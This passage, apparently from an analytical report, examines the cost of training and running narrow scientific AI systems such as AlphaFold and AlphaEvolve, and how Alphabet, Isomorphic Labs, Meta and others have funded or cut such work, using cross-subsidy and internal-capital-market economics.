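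SandboxAQ, which contributed to the project, lists 40 million hours on ordinary processors for generating data and 5 million hours on GPUs (chips such as the A100 and H100), not counting model training. At $2 an hour, the GPU time alone comes to $10 million, so the two accounts roughly agree. The final run cost $412,000, less than 3% of the $17 million. However, OpenFold publishes its training data, so the next team can avoid most of this expense.

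GNoME's data came from calculation too. Each of the 2.2 million structures that Merchant and colleagues reported had to pass at least one check with DFT, the approximate quantum calculation. The time a check takes rises steeply with the number of electrons, so a small crystal is much cheaper to check than a large one. At an assumed average of $1 to $10 per check, the successful checks alone would cost $2.2 million to $22 million.

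Failed checks also cost money, and the networks helped most by reducing them. As the success rate rose from under 6% to over 80%, the number of checks per stable crystal fell from more than 16 to fewer than 1.25. Laboratory work would be an extra expense. Making and testing even 1% of the 381,000 final candidates would mean working on more than 3,800 crystals.

### Running the finished system

A single AlphaFold prediction costs very little. On an older Nvidia GPU, each of AlphaFold 2's five networks takes about 1.1 minutes for a protein of 384 amino acids and 2.1 hours for one of 2,500. At $2 per GPU-hour, running all five costs about 18 cents for the smaller protein and $21 for the larger one. The larger one could cost four times as much, because Jumper and colleagues reserved four GPUs to have enough memory. With DeepMind's CASP14 settings, a prediction takes about eight times as long,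 because the network repeats much of the work with different random choices. The team later found that the repetition made almost no difference to accuracy and dropped it.

An ordinary laboratory can also afford to use AlphaFold 3 for research. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), which compares the system's results on different types of chip, puts its main set of tests at about 202 machine-hours and $249 at list prices.

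DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute offer a free public database of more than 214 million predicted structures, according to *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins*. If the average protein took 1.1 minutes on one network, filling the database would have taken 3.9 million GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, that is about $8 million, more than 200 times the cost of the final training run. Using all five networks would have cost about $39 million.

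DeepMind also runs a free AlphaFold 3 server, which allowed each user 30 predictions a day when that study came out. If each prediction takes three minutes on an H100, a user who makes all 30 costs about $7 a day, and ten thousand such users would cost about $26 million a year. Most people surely use less, but the cost grows with the number of users, and a free service has no revenue to cover it.

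Some problems also need many attempts. Abramson and colleagues normally ran AlphaFold 3 from five random starting points, but for antibodies its best predictions kept improving with as many as 1,000, which takes 200 times as much computing for one answer.

### How general models and agents compare

*The price of the frontier* (Poleg) charts Epoch AI's estimates of the cost of the most expensive training run to date. By July 2026 that cost had reached hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. If the run cost $300 million, it cost almost 9,000 times as much as training AlphaFold 2 and more than 700 times as much as training OpenFold3. The true gap is probably wider, because Epoch AI counts energy and hardware wear, whereas the figures for the protein models are rental prices.

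The developers' total budgets are larger still. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, or roughly OpenFold3's entire $17 million every four hours.

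AlphaFold's developers pay for training once and then pay cents for most answers, while the user of an agent such as AlphaEvolve pays for a new search on every problem. Suppose a search tries 5,000 programs, each proposal from the language model costs 10 cents, and each program takes an hour to test on an H100. The proposals cost $500 and the tests about $24,000. Using a stronger model with longer reasoning might raise the cost of each proposal to $5, or $25,000 in total. If an ordinary processor can score a program in seconds, the tests cost almost nothing. On these assumptions, one hard problem costs between several hundred dollars and about $50,000. The upper end exceeds the cost of AlphaFold 2's final training run.

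That price leaves out the training of the language model, which the assistant's customers already pay for. AlphaEvolve's incremental cost is what Google would save by dropping it and keeping everything else. Its stand-alone cost is what a firm that made nothing else would spend on it. The two costs would differ by hundreds of millions of dollars if that firm had to train its own frontier model, but it could rent a model or use an open one instead.

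The two costs are much closer for AlphaFold. It uses nothing from Gemini itself, so owning Gemini saves DeepMind little on AlphaFold beyond the savings from shared chips, software and staff. Owning an assistant therefore saves the most on AlphaEvolve, which is restricted only in how people use it.

Systems like AlphaFold can also find other backers. Understanding AI divides OpenFold3's $17 million of computing among 37 contributors, about $460,000 each, and judges this cheaper than licensing a commercial model. The drug companies among them also get early access, a say in research priorities and less dependence on Google. Narrow systems therefore do not need an assistant's revenue just to pay for computing. A subsidy would do more good if it paid for several years of staff, laboratory data in fields without a public archive, and free services that nobody else wants to fund.

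### What a broader system might cost

Nobody knows what Hubinger's STEM AI would cost, because nobody has built a system that reasons across science and engineering in general without human text. The step from AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3 gives a small hint, though it stayed within structural biology. Extending the method from proteins to DNA, RNA and drug molecules raised the price of the open reproduction's final run from about $52,000 to $412,000, and OpenFold had to generate about 100 times as much data. AlQuraishi said that the different types of molecule were "often in contention", so improving results for one could worsen them for another.

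A general science system might need as much computing as a frontier assistant, or more. An assistant learns much of its science from text people have written. A system that couldn't be trained on such text would have to get the same knowledge from simulations and measurements, which somebody would have to pay for. Starting from an assistant's weights would be cheaper but would carry over its models of humans.

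At this scale, whether the system gets built at all could depend on a rich parent company. A $300 million training run would cost almost 18 times as much as all the computing donated to OpenFold3. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The same run would use 0.6% of the 2026 amount.

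## Who has paid for Google DeepMind's science?

Search advertising has paid for most of Google DeepMind's science. AlphaFold 2 won a protein-structure prediction contest in 2020, three years before Google released Gemini, so revenue from an assistant could not have funded it. Outside investors have since put large sums into Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that builds on AlphaFold to design drugs. Whether any of this counts as a cross-subsidy depends on whether the science earns less than it adds to Alphabet's costs.

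### How economists test for a cross-subsidy

The economist Gerald Faulhaber defined cross-subsidy rigorously in a 1975 paper, *Cross-Subsidization: Pricing in Public Enterprises*. Regulators still cite it because they often need to know whether a company is using proceeds from a monopoly in one market to support a product in another. *Tests for assessing cross subsidy in Australia*, from the ACCC, Australia's competition regulator, summarizes the definition. A product receives a subsidy if its revenue is below its incremental cost, and provides one if its revenue is above its stand-alone cost.

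Suppose an assistant alone would cost 100 to provide, a science system alone would cost 20, and one firm could provide both for 110. Dropping the science system would cut the firm's costs from 110 to 100, so the incremental cost of the science system is 10. If the firm breaks even, the two products together earn 110.

| | Science earns 6 | Science earns 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's revenue | 104 | 98 |
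| Science revenue minus its incremental cost of 10 | −4 | +2 |
| Assistant's revenue minus its stand-alone cost of 100 | +4 | −2 |
| Does the assistant subsidise science? | Yes | No |

When science earns 6, the assistant's customers make up the missing 4, so they pay 4 more than they would pay a firm that offered only the assistant. When science earns 12, they pay 2 less than they would pay that firm. Science then helps pay for things the two products share, even though it earns far less than the 20 it would cost on its own.

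A science system that earns 12 would bankrupt an independent firm, but a hybrid developer would be better off keeping it. A system that earns between 10 and 20 needs the developer's shared resources but no subsidy. Sharing can therefore replace a subsidy, although some kinds of sharing would weaken the restriction.

The two tests can disagree when the firm makes a profit or a loss. *Maximizing US Postal Service Profits from Competitive Products* adds a similar qualification when it applies them to the American post office. If the assistant earns 130 and science earns 12, the assistant brings in more than its stand-alone cost, but the excess goes to shareholders and science still covers its incremental cost. If the assistant earns 80 and science earns 6, science falls short of its incremental cost, but the assistant doesn't cover its own costs either, so investors are covering both shortfalls.

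Thirty years after his original paper, Faulhaber wrote in *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services* (2005) that people had often misunderstood and misapplied the tests. One easy mistake is to divide up the shared costs. An accountant who split the 110 in proportion to stand-alone costs would assign about 18 to science and report that revenue of 12 left a loss of 6. If the firm then dropped science, it would lose 12 in revenue and save 10 in costs.

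Groups of products need testing as well as single ones. Suppose a science laboratory costs 4 to run and houses two projects, each of which costs 3 and earns 4. Each project passes the test, because closing it would save only 3. But closing both would also save the cost of the laboratory, for a total of 10, and together they earn only 8. In the same way, AlphaFold could cover its own incremental cost while Google DeepMind's science as a whole did not.

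### DeepMind's accounts

DeepMind's UK company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, had turnover of £1,325 million in 2024, according to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements*. Other Alphabet companies paid all of it, for research and development. The company made a profit of £174 million after tax.

This profit follows from the way the group sets DeepMind's fees, so it doesn't show that science is profitable. DeepMind adds a margin to its costs when it calculates what to charge, so it can make a profit whether or not anyone outside Alphabet wants the research. Its turnover in 2024 was about 19% higher than its administration expenses. If it had spent twice as much and every project had failed, the same margin would have roughly doubled its profit.

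Large groups commonly set internal prices like this for tax reasons. Tax authorities expect a subsidiary to charge its parent about what an independent contractor would, since a group could otherwise shift profits to wherever taxes are lowest. DeepMind's profit helps determine how much tax it owes in Britain, but it is a very poor measure of what the research is worth to Google, which could be much more or much less than the fee.

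Most of DeepMind's costs are also payments within Alphabet. Other Alphabet companies employ its staff and bill it for them, and staff and related costs were £1,012 million in 2024. DeepMind's turnover fell by £202 million that year while its profit rose by £61 million, mainly because the group billed it for less. In 2023 it also paid its parent company a £175 million dividend. Money therefore passes from Google to DeepMind and partly back without involving a customer.

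In 2019 DeepMind lost about £477 million on turnover of £266 million, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed to the group. Turnover tripled to £826 million in 2020 because Alphabet paid DeepMind more, not because the company had found outside customers. That year DeepMind reported its first profit, of £44 million. It did much of the work on AlphaFold 2 while it was still reporting losses, and at the end of 2024 its accumulated losses still stood at £559 million.

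DeepMind's revenue came to more than $7.8 billion over the five years to 2024, with no sign of a customer outside Alphabet. Its filings also show that more than $9.6 billion of Google's capital went into operating expenses. The difference between the two figures is not a loss, because the revenue was also Google's money and the second figure may cover a different period.

### Why nobody outside can calculate the subsidy

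The incremental cost test depends on how much Alphabet would save by ending its science projects and keeping Gemini, and Alphabet doesn't publish that figure. DeepMind's accounts don't break down its turnover, so they don't separate AlphaFold from Gemini. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish separate science costs either.

The UK total isn't even an upper limit, because it covers one company and Google DeepMind also includes the former Google Brain teams, which joined in 2023. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Google concentrated its AI leadership in California in August 2026, so the UK company's share of the work may have changed since then.

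The cost of computing is probably missing from DeepMind's accounts as well. Its equipment and furniture had a book value of £176,000 at the end of 2024, so its chips must belong to somebody else. After staff and related costs, only about £102 million of its administration expenses remains for everything else, including any computing that the group bills to it, which is very little for a leading AI developer.

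As a rough estimate, if 10% of the UK company's staff and related costs went on science, that would be about £101 million, or $130 million at 2024 exchange rates. At 30%, the figure would be about £304 million, or $390 million. Both percentages are guesses, and both totals leave out computing and staff elsewhere.

The figures can also take up to nine months after the end of the year to appear. DeepMind had until 30 September 2025 to file its accounts for 2024, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for DeepMind Technologies Limited*. Even then, an outsider watching for cuts to science would see only a total that combines science with everything else.

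### Free data and AlphaEvolve

The free AlphaFold database and server earn nothing, and AlphaFold is not a significant source of revenue for Alphabet. AlphaFold fails the incremental cost test if only direct sales are counted.

That result depends on what one counts as revenue. AlphaFold brought DeepMind a share of a Nobel Prize, which may have helped it recruit researchers who then worked on Gemini. It also gave Alphabet the basis for a drug company. A firm that spends money now because it expects more later is investing, even if another product supplies the cash. This affects how long the funding lasts, because a firm has reason to stop investing once it no longer expects a return.

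AlphaEvolve is the only one of the three systems that Google sells directly, but Google Cloud doesn't report what customers spend on it. Its total revenue was $31 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). If AlphaEvolve had brought in $50 million that quarter, that would have been less than 0.2% of the total, too little for outsiders to notice.

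AlphaEvolve's own earnings would be hard to determine even with a sales figure. A customer who runs a search also uses Gemini and often rents chips to test the programs. Some of that spending would have gone to Google anyway, because the customer would have used the same chips for something else. The incremental test should count only the spending that would disappear if Google withdrew AlphaEvolve.

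AlphaEvolve also saves Google money, which counts the same as revenue for this test. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's machines, which recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average. Gerut reports that Alphabet's capital spending was $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If Google would otherwise have needed 0.7% more of everything it bought, the rule was worth about $360 million in that quarter. This estimate is high because some of the spending goes on things other than computing, but a tenth of the $360 million would still pay for hundreds of expensive searches.

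AlphaEvolve therefore has the best case for paying its own way, although it is also the least restricted of the three.

### Isomorphic Labs

Alphabet founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 as a legally separate company to turn AlphaFold's methods into medicines. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, also leads Isomorphic. Alphabet funded it at first. Sifted's *DeepMind AI drug discovery spinout Isomorphic Labs quadruples R&D spend* (2024) reports that Isomorphic had no turnover in 2023 and lost £60 million, up from £17 million the year before, as its staff grew from 43 to 71. In August 2024 it raised £182 million from its immediate parent, an American company that Alphabet owns, enough to cover three years of losses at the 2023 rate.

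Drug companies were the first outsiders to pay. In January 2024, Isomorphic Labs (2024) announced partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth nearly $3 billion, plus royalties on any drugs that reach the market. Lilly agreed to pay only $45 million upfront, and up to $1.7 billion if the work met certain targets. Novartis paid $37.5 million upfront and promised up to $1.2 billion more on similar terms, according to BioSpace's *AI-fueled Isomorphic bags $2.1B, the second largest biotech round ever*.

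The two upfront payments add up to $82.5 million, less than 3% of the headline figure and roughly enough to cover Isomorphic's loss for 2023. If Isomorphic earned a tenth of the conditional payments, it would receive another $290 million, probably over many years. Isomorphic announced an expansion of the Novartis partnership in February 2025 and a new partnership with Johnson & Johnson in January 2026.

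Investors have put far more into Isomorphic Labs than the drug companies have so far paid it upfront. In March 2025, Isomorphic Labs (2025) announced its first external funding round, a $600 million round led by the American investment firm Thrive Capital. A second round raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. Isomorphic Labs (2026) lists Thrive, the Emirati fund MGX, Singapore's Temasek and the UK Sovereign AI Fund among the investors in that round.

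Some of this "external" money came from Alphabet and its funds. Alphabet and GV, its venture capital arm, invested in both rounds, and CapitalG, another Alphabet fund, joined the second. Isomorphic's announcements don't give the amount each investor contributed, so the outsiders' share of the $2.7 billion is unknown.

Isomorphic was in early talks in October 2026 to raise more money at a valuation of $40 billion to $50 billion, up from about $17.5 billion, according to Koopman (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s London AI drug spinout eyes $50bn valuation*. It had not yet tested any of its own drugs in people and aimed to start its first clinical trials by the end of 2026, a year later than the date Hassabis had given in early 2025.

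If Isomorphic's $17.5 billion valuation is roughly right, AlphaFold 2 may have been one of Alphabet's better investments. Two years of staff on the project cost an assumed $20 million (see the previous section). Crediting AlphaFold 2 with 1% of Isomorphic's value would give $175 million, almost nine times as much. But a valuation is a forecast, and it provides no money for salaries until someone buys shares. Most drugs that enter clinical trials fail, so Isomorphic could turn out to be worth much less.

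Isomorphic's funding is nevertheless the best evidence that a system like AlphaFold can attract money without an assistant business behind it. Thrive and Temasek expected Isomorphic's own revenue to exceed its costs one day, and were not subsidising science with chatbot revenue. But they invested only after Alphabet had paid for AlphaFold and for Isomorphic's first years, when the risk was highest. A rich parent company may be most useful before a system's results are good enough to attract outside investors.

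The example may not apply to other sciences. One successful drug can earn billions, and patents stop competitors from copying it. Investors have much less reason to back GNoME, because no one will pay for a new crystal until it has proved useful, and Cheetham and Seshadri found little sign that GNoME's crystals had done so. Fields such as mathematics produce even less that can be sold.

Outside money has also changed how open the work is. DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's design and gave away its predictions, but Scientific American reports that Isomorphic has no plans to reveal the "secret sauce" behind its newer drug design engine. Secrecy makes commercial sense because drug companies would pay less for a tool their competitors could copy. But it means outsiders can't check whether the engine's training restricts it as AlphaFold's does, and Isomorphic could add a language model without telling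 anyone.

### Do assistants produce a surplus?

A general assistant can fund restricted systems only if it earns more than it costs. Google's record doesn't show whether an assistant can do this, because most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising. Alphabet (2025) reported revenue of $102.3 billion for the third quarter of 2025, of which $74.2 billion came from advertising. Google Services, which includes search and YouTube, made an operating profit of $33.5 billion, compared with $3.6 billion for Google Cloud. The results don't report Gemini or science separately.

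Alphabet would struggle to say exactly how much Gemini earns. People pay for subscriptions and businesses pay for access through Google Cloud, but Gemini also writes answers inside Google Search. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) reported that search revenue had grown by 17% in a year and described the company's AI features as central to that growth. If people would otherwise have taken their questions to ChatGPT, Gemini is protecting advertising revenue that should count towards its earnings. If they would have used Google anyway, Gemini has mostly raised the cost of answering each search.

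Search revenue then fell short of investors' expectations in the third quarter, and Alphabet's shares dropped, according to The Irish Times' *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss* (2026). One disappointing quarter doesn't show that assistants are taking searches away from Google. But if they ever do on a large scale, they would shrink the business that has paid for DeepMind's science, and Gemini would have to make up the lost income before it could add to Alphabet's total.

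Alphabet is also spending more cash than its business brings in. Its free cash flow, the cash left from running the business after paying for buildings and equipment, was negative $5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Irish Times. In the third quarter it was negative $9.1 billion, even though the company made a profit of $26.2 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Alphabet can make a profit while its free cash flow is negative because it pays for a chip at once but spreads the cost over several years when it calculates its profit.

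In that quarter, Alphabet's capital spending equalled 121% of the cash its operations produced. It sold $12.4 billion of stock and borrowed $28.7 billion by selling notes. Rijo calculates that Alphabet would have to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last three months of the year to carry out its plans for 2026.

Advertising paid for AlphaFold, but it no longer covers everything Alphabet wants to do. If Alphabet added a science project in late 2026, it would have to cut something else, raise more money or use savings. It could easily afford the project. The UK company's entire administrative expenses for 2024 were about $1.4 billion, less than 3% of what Alphabet spent on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026. The shortage of cash comes almost entirely from the race to build data centres, and much of that capacity serves assistants and other general AI.

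Developers without a search business depend more directly on their assistants. At Anthropic and OpenAI, revenue from the assistant has to cover salaries and the billions that each company spends on computing before any is left for science. Rapid revenue growth is not enough if costs grow just as fast.

Both companies have raised large amounts from investors so that they can spend more than their revenue. When either does, it is in the same position as the firm whose assistant earned 80. It can still run a science project, but with money from investors rather than customers. Those investors mostly bought a share in an assistant business, and they may be less patient with science that, like Isomorphic's drugs, could take a decade to earn anything.

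## Does the parent company keep paying when competition tightens?

Alphabet kept paying for science as competition tightened in 2025 and 2026, but changed what it paid for. Google DeepMind broke up the team behind AlphaFold and moved many of its researchers to Gemini, while continuing to release specialised models of the human genome. Meta and OpenAI have also closed or broken up science teams. Economists have seen a similar pattern in other industries, where units that spend more than they earn are the most exposed to cuts.

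### The break-up of the AlphaFold team

In June 2025 Google gave DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the additional role of chief AI architect. In that role he reported directly to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, according to Semafor's *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*. He also remained on the staff of Demis Hassabis, who still ran DeepMind.

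In the first half of 2026, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, moved to an internal Google group called Code Strike. So did Jonas Adler, another AlphaFold researcher. Google had set up the group to improve its coding AI and catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*.

Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, put Google's models roughly six months behind the best at coding, the task that was using most of the industry's computing power. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google unveiled in May, had missed three release deadlines. Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on the company's failure to prioritize coding.

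Jumper didn't stay long at Code Strike. On 19 June he announced that he was leaving for Anthropic after nearly nine years at DeepMind (Singh, 2026, *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). Adler and a third AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel, decided to join him. In the same week Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, to OpenAI. Employees told Nolan that people were leaving because rivals were recruiting aggressively and because staff were frustrated at falling behind and wanted shares in companies that had not yet gone public. These reasons apply to Gemini's staff as much as to scientists, so Jumper's departure is weak evidence of how Google valued science, and his earlier transfer to a coding team is stronger evidence.

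On 29 July the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. The newspaper analysed recent job moves and found that DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors within the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. DeepMind confirmed that they had gone to projects involving Gemini and to work on enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics. Others had moved to Isomorphic Labs. Almost a quarter of the papers' full-time DeepMind authors had left altogether.

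Losing a quarter of a group at these rates would not be remarkable at a technology company. The AlphaFold 2 paper came out in July 2021 and the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024. If the departures were spread over the five years since the earlier paper, about 6% of those remaining left each year. If they all came after the later paper, the rate is about 12%. The reassignments are better evidence of Google's priorities, because Google had to approve them.

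Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, told the Financial Times that for nine years the lab had given each project a concrete goal within some "grand challenge", but that "the strategy has evolved". DeepMind now also builds systems that run on Gemini, help scientists in many fields and may eventually automate parts of research. The Decoder concluded that DeepMind was abandoning its old approach. Kohli's account is milder, since he described adding to the old work as well as moving away from it. In Engadget's *Google DeepMind disbands its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold team*, DeepMind said that many of AlphaFold's researchers still drove "scientific and technological advances" across Google, DeepMind and Isomorphic. That description is broad enough to include improving a coding assistant as well as developing a new enzyme.

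### Hassabis steps back

A week later, on 5 August, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He continued to lead Isomorphic. Kavukcuoglu took over the lab as a senior vice president under Pichai. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which contains messages to staff from Pichai and Hassabis, Pichai listed Kavukcuoglu's responsibilities as Gemini's development, frontier AI research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve developers. He didn't mention the science programme, though frontier research could include it. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, Kavukcuoglu said in his own memo that his main concern was a clear path to "delivering on our ambitious Gemini roadmap".

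The headlines seem to have overstated how sudden the change was and how much of a defeat it was for science. Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking told Albergotti that he had been handing over his duties for at least a year and that nobody had forced him out. He had little enthusiasm for consumer products and was most animated when he talked about Isomorphic. A Google spokesperson told Nolan that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

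But DeepMind's science had lost an advocate who controlled the lab's daily priorities. Scientific American reported that Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away had caused friction inside Google because it brought prestige but little direct revenue. He could make that decision because he ran DeepMind, whereas as chair he advises the people who run it. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that some employees saw his successor's lesser title as a further loss of influence for the lab.

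Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left on the same day to start Discovery Loop with three colleagues. The company aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. It is a public benefit corporation, which may pursue a public purpose alongside profit. In *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Nolan (2026) reports that Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply computing. Dean said that being outside a public company let the team make choices that weren't purely in its financial interest. So Alphabet is paying for some scientific work that its own senior researchers thought they could do better elsewhere.

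### Had AlphaFold finished its job?

Two outside scientists were not alarmed by the break-up. John Moult, who co-founded the CASP contest and said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" protein structure prediction, told Scientific American that it was natural for DeepMind to look for another mission. Debora Marks, a Harvard biologist whose group helped lay the groundwork for AlphaFold, agreed, asking, "Why would you carry on if you were already done?"

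DeepMind also told the magazine that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. If so, they came before August 2025, long before Gemini 3.5 Pro began to miss its deadlines, and the coding crisis of 2026 can't explain them. The crisis is a much better explanation for the transfer of Jumper and Adler to Code Strike.

Moult himself pointed out a limit to his argument, which is that AlphaFold had largely solved a particular benchmark problem. Many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those shapes or how other molecules will bind to them. A company that wanted to keep a protein team therefore still had plenty of work for it.

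After an earlier success in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold team spent years on AlphaFold 3. By 2026, Isomorphic had taken over drug design, the most profitable next step, and Google badly needed strong researchers for its general models. DeepMind may have been able to spare the AlphaFold team because its work was complete, but that doesn't explain why the people it spared went to Gemini.

Some of the team's researchers moved to enzymes, fusion or genomics, as they might after finishing a project, while others moved to Gemini, which would fit a company under pressure. Nobody has published how many went each way, and those numbers would be better evidence about the future of the subsidy than the team's closure is.

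Moult doubts that the break-up will harm users much, because other groups have reproduced AlphaFold and built on it. DeepMind has kept the public database and prediction server running. It had also released AlphaFold 3's prediction code and let academics use the trained weights. This protects users if Google loses interest, but it doesn't fund new work.

### What DeepMind still builds

DeepMind's genome work continued after the AlphaFold team had gone. Its AlphaGenome model predicts how changes in DNA affect biological processes, such as how strongly a cell uses a gene. In September 2026 DeepMind used it to catalogue all 9 billion possible single-letter changes in the human genome. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) describes the catalogue as more than 30 times larger than the AlphaFold database. Each change gets a score that combines predictions from AlphaGenome and AlphaMissense,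 a model that estimates whether an altered protein will cause harm.

Gareth Hawkes, a geneticist at the University of Exeter, has already applied the catalogue to the genomes of more than 54,000 people. By grouping rare changes according to their predicted effects, he found 22% more associations between protein levels and the parts of the genome that don't code for proteins. Academics can use the catalogue for free, and DeepMind plans to offer it to businesses through Google Cloud.

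AlphaGenome 2 followed on 11 November. Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaGenome 2*, present it as a model that connects single-cell biology with human genetics. Kohli had announced the change of strategy three months earlier, but he was still a named author on this specialised model. By then Google had also released Gemini 4 Argon, the delayed successor to the Gemini 3 models, which Dotson (2026), in *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model*, dates to late September.

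Keeping old results online is much weaker evidence of commitment than building a new model, because a company could stop all new work in a field and still afford to keep its databases open for decades. The AlphaGenome catalogue takes up one petabyte (a million gigabytes), which costs about $20,000 a month to store at a typical cloud price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month. The AlphaFold database is less than a thirtieth of the size and would cost under $700 a month.

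DeepMind increasingly connects its specialised models to general ones. Scientists can use the AlphaGenome catalogue from Antigravity, Google's platform for AI agents. In October, Tian, Bileschi and colleagues (2026) presented the platform in *Google Antigravity* as a workbench for finding new antimicrobial peptides (short protein-like chains that kill microbes) in hours. A genome model doesn't learn about people when an agent uses it, but the combined system includes the agent's models of people. Scientists who want only the restricted part can use it on its own as long as Google keeps offering it separately.

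### How companies choose between their units

A company's headquarters can move profits from one unit to another because it controls both, whereas a bank that lends to two firms can't take profits from one and give them to the other. The economist Jeremy Stein (1997) called this "winner-picking" in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*. In his model, outside investors won't finance every worthwhile project, because they can't fully trust managers who enjoy running large ones. Headquarters therefore has to rank its projects, and a good project can lose its funding because a better one has appeared.

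Suppose a hybrid developer can raise 100. Its science project needs 10 and will return 15. Its assistant needs 90, and spending another 10 on it would return 12, so headquarters funds the science project. Then a rival releases a much better assistant, and spending the extra 10 on the company's own assistant would now prevent the loss of customers worth 20, so headquarters moves the money there. The science project would still return 15, and the company would still fund it if it could raise 110.

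In Stein's model this is how headquarters creates value, since the same 10 now returns 20 instead of 15. But headquarters ranks projects by their returns to the company. If a science system gives its results away, or makes AI safer for everyone, most of the benefit goes to people outside the company and is left out of the ranking. A developer could therefore choose the best projects for its shareholders and still close the one that mattered most to the public.

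Stein also expected headquarters to choose best when comparing a few similar projects. If managers overrate all their projects by the same amount, they still rank them correctly. A protein model and a chatbot have little in common, so managers could easily overrate one and not the other.

Companies don't always move money towards their strongest units. Scharfstein and Stein (2000), in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, argued that managers of weak units have more reason to lobby, and that headquarters may give them larger budgets to keep them cooperative. Internal politics can therefore protect a science unit as well as threaten it. That protection depends on someone influential lobbying for the unit, so Hassabis's change of role matters more.

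### What happened when oil prices fell

It is hard to test whether trouble in one unit causes cuts in another, because the prospects of both may have worsened together. Owen Lamont's *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997) uses an unusually clean case, the fall in the price of crude oil from about $27 a barrel in December 1985 to under $13 the following March. Oil companies lost a great deal of income, but many also owned businesses that had little to do with oil, so the price fall gave those businesses no reason of their own to invest less.

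Lamont studied 26 companies that got at least a quarter of their cash flow from oil, and 40 of their units in other industries. He left out industries whose profits tended to rise and fall with the oil price. He compared each unit's investment, as a share of its sales, with that of the typical firm in the same industry. This comparison removes the effect of changes that hit the whole industry, such as a fall in demand for its products.

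In 1986 the oil companies' non-oil units cut investment significantly more than their industries did. Chevron, for example, reduced its planned capital and exploration budget by about 30% and spread the cuts across its operations. The most important result for science funding is that the cuts fell mainly on units that had invested more than their own cash flow in 1985, with the rest of the company subsidising them.

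The study covers one shock and 40 units, so it can't give a reliable estimate of how much a science laboratory would lose. It also doesn't show that the cuts were mistakes. Critics had long accused oil companies of wasting money on businesses they didn't understand, and some of the cuts may have been justified. But the study gives good reason to think that a subsidised unit depends on the fortunes of the business that pays for it, even when the unit's own work is going well.

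Unlike the oil companies, Alphabet in 2026 had not seen its profits collapse, and it could still borrow heavily despite its negative free cash flow. Winner-picking therefore explains the AlphaFold moves better than a shortage of money does. The oil companies are a better guide to what would happen if revenue from search or assistants fell sharply. AlphaFold and AlphaGenome, which Google largely gives away, would then be in the same position as the units that lost most in 1986.

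Skilled researchers may matter more than money. Alphabet can sell bonds to build another data centre, but it can't quickly find another 20 researchers as good as AlphaFold's. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Google usually responds to failure with a huge reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". A science team that costs a tiny share of the company's budget can still be a target for reassignment because the assistant team wants its people, and the risk rises with how good they are.

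### Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and ByteDance

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave up its protein work more abruptly than Google. Its researchers had built ESMFold, which predicts protein structures without the alignments of related sequences that AlphaFold uses. They trained its underlying model to fill in hidden amino acids, so its training restricted it in the same way that AlphaFold's did. In 2022 they released predictions for more than 600 million proteins, mostly from microbes.

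Meta laid the team off in spring 2023, during a round of cuts in what its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called a "year of efficiency". Former members founded EvolutionaryScale, which announced $142 million of funding in June 2024 from investors including Amazon and Nvidia's venture capital arm. The company's new model, ESM3, could design proteins as well as predict their shapes. In November 2025 the team joined Biohub, a research organisation funded by Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan. Alexander Rives, who had led the work at Meta, became Biohub's head of science.

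Zuckerberg's fortune comes mainly from Meta shares, so the advertising business is again indirectly supporting some of the same scientists. However, Meta's managers no longer have to weigh protein research against their next product. A philanthropist can also lose interest, but competition from a rival's chatbot would not be the reason.

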